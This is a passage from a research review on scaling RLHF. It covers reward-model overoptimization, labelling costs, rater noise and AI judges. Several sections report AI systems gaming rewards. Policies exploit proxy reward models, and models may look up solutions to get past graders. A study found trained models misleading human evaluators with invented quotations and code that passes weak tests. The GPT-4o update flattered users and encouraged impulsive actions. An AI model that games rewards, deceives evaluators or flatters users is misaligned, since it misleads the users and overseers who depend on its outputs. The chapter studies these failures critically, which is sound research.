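Their model contains a large collection of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes each answer admissible with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, between answers picked without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt, and a divergence budget of $K$ nats. The gain $\Delta$ is the average gold reward of the policy's answers minus that of a policy that chooses without knowing anything about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues prove that

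$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ follows from a general inequality. The average of any quantity $f$ under a new policy is at most the KL divergence from the old policy plus the logarithm of the old policy's average of $e^f$. Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the mean, where $t$ is any positive number. If the old policy ignores rewards, its answers have normally distributed rewards, and the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives

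$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which minimizes the right side, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Gold reward can therefore rise by at most two standard deviations at two nats and at most four at eight nats, however much data the developer has.

The limit from $M$ holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The developer knows nothing about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, at most about $2pM$ of the compared answers are admissible, and at most the developer can learn which of these is best. Let $Z$ be the best answer's lead over the mean, or zero if none is above the mean. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for these answers, because the sum includes the best one. Taking averages and logarithms gives the same inequality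 as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and the same choice of $t$ completes the proof.

The logarithm comes from how quickly the tail of a normal distribution thins out. By this bound, the best of 100 answers averages at most 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages at most 4.3.

Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can achieve at least $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71 percent, of the upper bound when $K$ and $M$ are large. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compares every pair and makes the policy favour the highest-ranked answers. With noisy labels, the result has the same form but requires more comparisons.

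The formula also suggests optimizing until the divergence reaches about $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers. Stopping earlier wastes information in the comparisons, and going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

The counting argument assumes that rewards are independent, so, like the information bound of Marklund and colleagues, it leaves out what a reward model can infer about answers that nobody compared. In the formula, $p$ roughly represents how well comparisons generalize between prompts. The theorem therefore suggests a curve that reward models might follow, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

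### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter model and grouped the answers into 300 separate pairs per prompt. The gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

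They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. They tried best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any $n$. This peak is the gold reward a developer could achieve with the comparisons, provided they knew when to stop increasing $n$.

They fitted four curves, each with two free parameters, to the peaks of ten 0.6-billion-parameter proxies with noiseless labels. The last column of the table below, calculated from the fitted curves, gives the total number of comparisons at which each curve would have risen as much again as it did between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

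| Gain grows with | $R^2$ | Comparisons for a second equal gain |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 | about 1.2 billion |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 | 150 million |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 | about 1.1 million |
| $M$ | 0.571 | about 600,000 |

In the first row, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises from 2.53 to 3.55 as the number of comparisons, $M$, grows from 600 to 300,000. Another rise of 1.02, to 4.57, requires $e^{4.57^2}$, or about 1.2 billion, comparisons. Under the logarithmic fit, each further gain of the same size requires 500 times as many comparisons.

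For the smallest proxy, these two curves did not differ significantly in fit, so the experiment doesn't show which is right. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the plain logarithm fitted that proxy slightly better, with an $R^2$ of 0.954 compared with 0.951. With noiseless labels, the root-log curve fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. But the predicted gains from the next doubling of data are similar. Going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add 9 percent of the earlier gain under one curve and 11 percent under the other.

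In the first chapter's terms, comparisons remain a binding constraint here because the gain keeps rising, but their shadow price falls sharply. Under the root-log fit, the 300,000th comparison adds about one seven-hundredth as much as the 600th. Whether it is still worth buying depends on its price and on what else the money could be spent on.

The figure of 1.2 billion comparisons is 4,000 times the size of the largest dataset, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Each training update used 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Part of the gain at the low end of the curve may therefore come from longer training as well as more information. The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so they increased $M$ only by adding prompts. Spreading the same number of comparisons over many more prompts might give a different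 curve.

As in Gao's experiments, the labels came from a model instead of people. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. As a check on best-of-n, they reweighted the existing answers using the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and got similar fits. An RL run has to find that solution through training, and it can reach outputs unlike any in a fixed pool.

### What happens in full training runs

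Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with between 9 and 200 billion parameters, mainly on mathematics, code and chat. They varied the number of mathematics questions used to train the reward model up to 11,000, and the number of labelled solutions per question from 5 to 40. More data improved the reward model. For a training set of a given size, using more questions with fewer solutions each gave a better reward model than using fewer questions with more solutions each. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct rather than which of two answers a person preferred.

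More data did little for the policy. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 training prompts, and the proxy reward rose throughout the run, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. Generating four answers per prompt instead of one helped noticeably, but going to sixteen added little. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for one with 200 billion.

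They also found that best-of-n improved results much more than PPO did with the same reward model. The reward model could therefore be used to select better answers than the trained policy learned to produce. When this happens, the optimization method also limits the result, and the peaks that Aouad and colleagues measured with best-of-n are higher than training would reach.

The study is from December 2024, and its conclusion that RLHF does not scale applies to the methods of the time. Results published soon afterwards showed that DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained more than 30 points on the AIME from RL with automatically checked answers, so the plateau was not a general property of RL.

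*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which adding five million new training prompts to an existing million brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined. The added prompts needed no human comparisons because the reward system scored the answers.

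The reward system explained part of the failure. For most tasks, it compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's answer higher. Answers to about 90 percent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references, and that the highest-scoring answers tended to show the most severe hacking. The new prompts had mostly given the policy more opportunities to exploit the reward model.

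Shen and colleagues then kept only the 10 percent of new prompts with the lowest scores, and results improved. Results got worse again when they kept 20 or 50 percent. They combined the selection with early training on mathematics and code, and the overall score from human evaluators rose modestly, from 64.4 to 67.6, for their larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters.

How long training kept raising test scores also depended on the kind of reward. Scores rose throughout the run on tasks where an automatic verifier checked the answers, and until about step 2,800 on tasks where a model compared answers with known correct ones. On tasks scored by a reward model trained on preferences, without a correct answer for reference, they rose only until about step 2,100. More prompts could not have extended the improvement on these tasks unless the reward also became more accurate.

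### Refreshing the comparisons

Gao's untested formula predicted large benefits from splitting training into rounds and fitting a reward model in each round to new comparisons of the policy's current outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion that labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round.

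The reward models became more robust from round to round, and the gold reward rose. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. By the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as in the first, so the improvement did not come only from newer comparisons.

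The starting point of each round also mattered. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, because training on the new reward model had to undo behavior learned from the old one. Restarting from the original model was more reliable, but it limited how far the policy could be optimized. In Gao's formula, the distances covered in successive rounds add up, but they do not when every round restarts from the original model.

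Updating the models more often keeps the comparisons closer to the current policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared four schedules for a 9-billion-parameter model. The first collected all comparisons from the initial policy. The second trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons. The third updated both models slightly after every 64 comparisons, and the fourth added a method for choosing which answers to compare.

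This fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the first one's performance at 200,000. Frequent updating alone had normally caused performance to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so the reduction in feedback depended on fixing this instability.

Their paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with one million comparisons achieving the same result as a billion. No run tested this projection, which relies on extending two fitted curves. The curve for the initial-policy method is extended 5,000 times beyond its data. The tenfold figure is better supported, but a larger reward model simulated all the human choices and also judged the results. The baseline is also weak, because many developers already collect comparisons in rounds and would save less by switching than a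 developer who collects everything at the start.

A large saving in labels can also correspond to a fairly small improvement in the model. Under the root-log fit, increasing the number of comparisons from 20,000 to 200,000 gives about a third of the gain from increasing it from 600 to 300,000. When a curve is this flat, any method that raises it slightly will appear to save a lot of data.

### Choosing what to compare

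Many comparisons give a reward model almost no information. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment expresses a positive or negative sentiment. A choice between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" is nearly useless for training, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows how the rater judges the comment. Active learning means selecting the more informative cases for labelling.

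Asghari and colleagues did this by generating 16 answers per prompt and giving the reward model an ensemble of 100 small output networks. For each pair of answers, every network predicted the probability that the rater would choose one over the other. The algorithm then sent the rater the pair on which these predictions varied most. Coste's ensembles instead used disagreement among their members to lower suspicious scores.

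Other groups report smaller savings. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration typically cut the number of comparisons needed to between a half and a fifth. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or exceeded the results of fixed datasets with as little as one sixth of the labelled data, using methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports higher rewards than random selection for the same number of labels, though a reward model supplied those labels.

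*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters using DPO on fresh outputs, and compared random pairs with pairs selected in two stages. They first picked the prompts for which the policy's output was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implied reward. This selection did not consistently improve the win rate, whether the labels came from small reward models or from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

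Active selection did help in one fragile case. When Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, its general ability sometimes collapsed if the pairs were chosen at random. With one judge, random pairs lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. The benefit mostly disappeared with stronger models.

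The results may conflict because the methods select different pairs. Oh and colleagues chose pairs on which the policy already showed a strong preference, while Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which the ensemble disagreed. Asghari and colleagues also kept a separate reward model, and when they tried updating the policy directly, as DPO does, the results were not competitive. But Melikidze and colleagues, like Oh and colleagues, favoured large predicted gaps and still report a saving, so the selection rule cannot be the whole explanation. Oh and colleagues also suggest that a capable model's outputs are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

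Theory gives some reason to expect mixed results. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee in which the number of labels needed depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. A method can therefore save many comparisons on one task and few on another.

A twentyfold increase in computing time is hard to justify when another model can label a pair almost for free, but it may be trivial next to a specialist's fee. *ActiveDPO* makes this argument for human annotation in general. But models supplied the labels in every experiment above for which the source is known, so the savings remain untested where labels are expensive and the savings would be worth most.

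### The RLHF trilemma

A single gold model scores responses by one consistent standard, but people disagree. More comparisons from the same group of raters bring the proxy closer to that group's preferences, which may differ from everyone else's. In the workshop paper *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is part of an "Alignment Trilemma", in which no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once.

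In their definitions, a policy is representative if its estimated value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the average value that the whole population assigns to it. Training is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A policy is robust if it remains acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$ under attacks and changing conditions. For a population of $n$ people and contexts with $d$ dimensions, they state that achieving representativeness and robustness together takes a number of operations that grows in proportion to

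$$\frac{2^{d}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta}$$

The argument depends on the exponential term, which amounts to treating $d$ yes-or-no features of a situation as $2^d$ separate cases, with nothing learned in one case applying to another. Preferences with more structure could be learned from far fewer comparisons. The paper gives no detailed proof, and its limitations section describes the results as sketches based on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the requirements.

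The conclusion is also extremely sensitive to $d$, which the paper does not measure for real preferences. With the paper's thresholds of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, a million people, and a constant of proportionality of 1, the formula gives about $10^{16}$ operations when $d = 50$, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds. When $d = 100$, it gives about $10^{31}$, far more than any training run to date has used.

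Diversity adds less to the requirement than the paper's discussion implies, because the paper defines representativeness only in terms of an average. A random sample of about 10,000 people is enough to estimate the average answer to a yes-or-no question to within one percentage point, however large the population. But a policy could meet this definition and still serve a minority badly. Protecting minorities would require a stricter definition and probably separate data on each group.

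Sahoo and colleagues say that current systems use only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, mostly from similar raters, and that global representation would need 10 to 100 million. The first figure is too low as a general description, since the public dataset from which Aouad and colleagues took their prompts contains about 140,000 human preferences. The second figure depends on the same worst-case reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues also write that today's systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits", so even by their account the trilemma does not yet limit RLHF. Recruiting different raters would be a more immediate remedy for unrepresentative feedback, and it could help even if the total number of comparisons stayed the same.

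## What does human feedback cost, and how good is it?

Developers publish little about what they pay for human comparisons or how good the raters' judgments are, so outsiders have to rely mostly on wages, interviews and a few experiments with paid raters.

### How developers buy comparisons

A laboratory can hire raters itself or go through a data vendor, a company that recruits and supervises them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a typical purchase from a vendor. The two sides first agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover difficult cases. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, which contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

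The vendor then delivers the comparisons in weekly batches. Lambert's example is a smaller contract of about $500,000 over six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and buyers discard a larger share of these early batches for quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the new comparisons should visibly improve the model. If a buyer paid for six equal batches and discarded half of the first two, each usable comparison would cost 20 percent more than the contract price suggests.

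The buyer also needs a working training pipeline by the time the data arrive. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement by the last weeks but must keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model. Postponing is also difficult, because vendors schedule their raters weeks or months ahead and favor customers with large budgets or well-known names.

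The timing of data collection matters because comparisons should be on-policy, here meaning that the compared answers come from the current model or a close relative. Models differ in how they write, so after a round of training or a switch to a new base model, some of the old comparisons cover answers the model no longer gives. Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, but he points to Llama 2, for which Meta collected data in 14 stages. Old comparisons keep some value, as Wolf and colleagues showed with their pooled data, but a developer that keeps changing its model has to keep buying new ones.

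### Prices per item

Lambert gives no price for a single comparison, but wages and working time allow an estimate. The short video clips that Christiano and colleagues used took seconds to compare, but reading takes longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long text was correct, or ten minutes to decide whether a program was. They paid evaluators more for correct judgments. The evaluators saw one answer at a time, and comparing two should take at least as long.

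Experts cost more. The vendor Mercor pays professionals, many of them with doctorates or law degrees, up to $200 an hour, according to The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025). Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that these workers receive 60 to 70 percent of what Mercor bills, so an hour at the top rate costs the customer around $300. Step-level labels, which mark every step of a solution as right or wrong, take more expert time than judging the solution as a whole.

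Developers buy RL environments to train models with automatic checks. An environment provides tools and a setting, such as a copy of a website, and each task in it comes with a grader that scores the result. People must still design the task and the grader, but a program can then apply their judgment to any number of attempts. For Epoch AI, a research institute, Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies to train ChatGPT Agent.

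| Item | Approximate price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two video clips, 2017 | under 1 cent | US minimum wage |
| Judgment of an answer about a long text | $1.50 to $3 | pay in the study by Wen and colleagues |
| Judgment of a program | $1 to $9 | pay in the same study |
| Ten-minute judgment by a top-paid expert | $50 | calculated from Mercor's rates |
| Step-level labels for a 15-step proof | $150 | same rates, assuming two minutes per step |
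| RL task with a grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | interviews by Barber and Denain |
| Simple website replica | $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed replica of a product such as Slack | $300,000 | one interviewee |

Exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four to five times as much as a shared license. Part of the price covers protection against reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this protection as the most important mark of quality. A model might, for instance, look up the solution online or find the corrected code in a later version of the same project. One founder said checking a grader for such loopholes takes "many many iterations".

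Unlike a comparison, a task with a sound grader remains valid when the policy changes, but it can become too easy. Interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, since a task it never solves provides no training signal. One suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70 percent.

A poor task can also waste more money on computing than it saved in labour. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from the startup Mechanize of about $2,400 in computing per task, but Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a few thousand dollars as a forecast for the following year. The calculation starts from attempts of about 100,000 tokens, which cost $1.50 each at the model Grok 4's public price, and assumes that attempts will become five times as long. Each attempt would then cost $7.50, so $2,400 would pay for 320 of them. Mechanize sells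 RL tasks, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories that expensive ones are worth the money.

### What the suppliers earn

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. AI model makers accounted for about 91 percent of the first-half revenue. In November 2026, chief executive Brendan Foody claimed gross sales of $250 million for the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Mercor pays most of this money to its contractors.

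Bloomberg reported that Scale AI, an older competitor, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and an expected $2 billion in 2025, figures that Zhu and Kang quote in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The 2025 forecast may have been too high. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in June of that year, and SemiAnalysis says Scale left a large gap for other suppliers to fill.

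None of these figures comes from published, audited accounts. Buyers' total spending is also hard to calculate. The Information reports that at some laboratories, individual teams or even individual researchers sign their own contracts with data startups.

### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train that year's leading models. They added up revenue estimates for major labelling suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox, and compared the total with the sum of publicly reported computing costs for models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They conclude that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continues.

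The comparison is uneven because supplier revenue includes work for every customer and every model, released or not, while the computing figure covers only the final training runs of selected models. Zhu and Kang state this limit in their footnotes. The computing figure therefore leaves out the research that came before those runs. If final runs made up less than 32 percent of all research computing, the same numbers would show human data costing less than research computing as a whole. The cost of a final run is also uncertain. To convert a run's operations into dollars, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in RL, which spends much of its time generating text.

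Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute the growth in labelling costs largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million faster than any previous company's. One small firm's growth can dominate an average of growth rates, but it should have much less effect on a total that includes Scale AI. The factor of 88 is therefore poor evidence of how quickly spending rose.

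The two case studies assume a price of $100 per training sample. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of computing. Its data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 samples and $360 of computing. Its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing.

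Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if the assumed price were ten times too high. The two would cost the same at $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. At the rate Wen and colleagues paid for judging an answer about a text, the MiniMax data would have cost $210,000 to $420,000, less than the computing. At the lowest usual price for an RL task, it would have cost $28 million. But MiniMax did not publish its labelling costs, and Zhu and Kang's calculation applies only if people labelled the samples, whereas developers can also generate data with another model. The computing figures also leave out the cost of pretraining the underlying models.

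Later estimates put spending on human data below spending on computing, though not far below for 2025. The article *Feeding the machine*, from late 2025, reports rough guesses by investors and industry insiders that laboratories were spending over $10 billion that year on training data, most of it from about five companies. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's research computing in 2025 therefore cost about as much as the whole industry spent on training data. According to a Financial Times report summarized in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), OpenAI's audited research and development spending in 2025, which includes more than computing, was about $19 billion.

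The gap appears to have widened in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though this presumably includes the cost of serving customers. Mercor earned about $560 million from all model makers combined in the first half of the year. Anthropic considered spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, according to a 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. One billion dollars is about a fortieth of what Anthropic would spend on computing and infrastructure in a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

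Human data is probably not the largest expense in training, but it can still limit results. Barber and Denain call creating good tasks a key bottleneck, because more computing power achieves little without them. Their interviewees had less trouble finding experts than managing them and checking their work, including making sure that contractors did not simply use language models. One founder said his company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Founders have an interest in describing their product as scarce, but people at AI laboratories also said quality control was hard. If they are right, a larger budget would help only as fast as vendors could train and supervise more people.

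### How often raters agree

Comparisons are noisy even when developers pay well for them. Suppose two raters each pick the better of two answers with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently. The probability $a$ that they agree is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The usual agreement of 60 to 75 percent cited by Coste and colleagues then means that a rater picks the better answer 72 to 85 percent of the time. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed 63 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 76 percent. A judgment this accurate conveys about 0.2 bits of information, compared with one bit for a perfect judgment. Taking the majority judgment of three such raters would raise accuracy to 85 percent, at three times the cost.

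This calculation treats all disagreement as error, but raters can also want different things. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier work in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30 percent of examples. Collecting more votes does not resolve differences in taste or correct a mistake that most raters share.

Wu also tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. In a series of trials, fifty people recruited online chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it called Lucifer a planet.

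The result casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their choices, because they chose before the swap. Some may also have noticed the swap without saying so, since 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of it. But Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 percent of the time, barely more often than chance.

Poor labels are also hard for a buyer to detect. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF data after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10 percent lowered the smaller model's accuracy on comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which measures the strength of the training signal, halved when 16 percent of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger. Errors on close pairs, where raters are least certain, did far more damage than the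 same number of errors on clear ones. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality, and the smaller model ranked answers partly by length. When Wu used this model to choose the best of up to 64 answers, the scores it gave its choices kept rising with the number of answers, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored those choices no higher than random ones.

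### When raters approve wrong answers

Raters' predictable mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because a model can learn to cause them. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models with PPO and asking people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote solutions to difficult problems. A pilot study had found that human evaluators relied on about two or three simple tests per program, so the reward was based on whether a program passed the two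 simplest available tests. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, on 250 questions for each task.

After training, the evaluators approved of the outputs more often, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The last column below covers only questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
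|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In one case, the evaluators would have done better by guessing. They used the full three minutes for the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after the model's training than before, so they had not become careless. The trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

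A later reanalysis weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. The program also cut off about 30 percent of the programming problems.

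Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. In the original setup, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. In a corrected setup with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent along with the proxy reward. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than one unusual feature of the setup.

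They corrected only this one experiment and did not repeat the human study, so the programming result remains untested. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, which shows that a policy can learn to fool people who have only a few minutes. But the policy learned this from a reward that could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and it usually lacked the information to answer correctly. The figures in the table are therefore poor estimates of what happens when developers avoid these faults.

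### Free feedback from users

Developers can also collect feedback from their users at almost no cost per judgment. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

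Users are in a poor position to judge flattery because the answers are about their own ideas and problems. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that encourages a bad decision long before finding out that the decision was bad.

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that paid raters in Anthropic's data were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since separating the two roles might reduce this bias. When ordinary users provide the ratings, the same person always does both.

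The case does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, named several other changes that may have contributed, and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. Still, the case illustrates why a developer may not notice such a problem. OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it. This test relied partly on the same kind of rating that the model had learned to earn, so a good result was poor evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI also had no specific test for flattery before release. Some of its expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users had responded well.

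## Can AI judges replace human judges?

Because human comparisons are expensive and noisy, developers often ask a language model to judge answers instead, a method called AI feedback. A model is faster and cheaper, and it applies the same instructions to every answer. But it tends to repeat the same mistakes, and RL rewards a policy for producing answers that trigger them.

### From labelled comparisons to rubrics

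The simplest way to replace human judges is to keep the RLHF pipeline but have a language model label the comparisons, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and its choices train the reward model.

The idea comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote a list of principles, called a constitution. A model criticized and revised its own answers according to these principles, and a model then chose the answer in each pair that better followed a principle from the list. People still compared answers for helpfulness. With written principles, developers can change the standard by editing a sentence, without retraining raters. However, if the AI judge misinterprets that sentence, the error can affect every label. *Reward Hacking in the Era of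 Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the target of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

The 2022 paper did not test whether AI labels work as well as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison at Google and also tried training without a reward model. In this direct method, the judge rates each rollout from 1 to 10 during training, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns 60 percent to 7 and 40 percent to 8, the score is 7.4. This avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes, but the judge has to run on every rollout.

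With a rubric, the developer also gives the judge specific criteria for each prompt. For a medical question, one criterion might be whether the answer names the symptoms that require urgent care. Rubrics have extended RL to tasks without a single correct answer, such as creative writing and health advice. They can also separate answers that a yes-or-no verdict would treat alike, which matters because GRPO learns only from reward differences between rollouts for the same prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often a judge gives the same reward to two rollouts for a prompt, and how often it does so for all of them.

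### Google's comparison of AI and human labels

Lee and colleagues used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 model label the same kinds of answer pairs that people had labelled in existing datasets. They showed it each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the first or second answer. For each task, they trained one reward model on the AI labels and one on the human labels, and used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy. People then rated the policies' answers, with three raters per item. The baseline in the table is the policy before RL.

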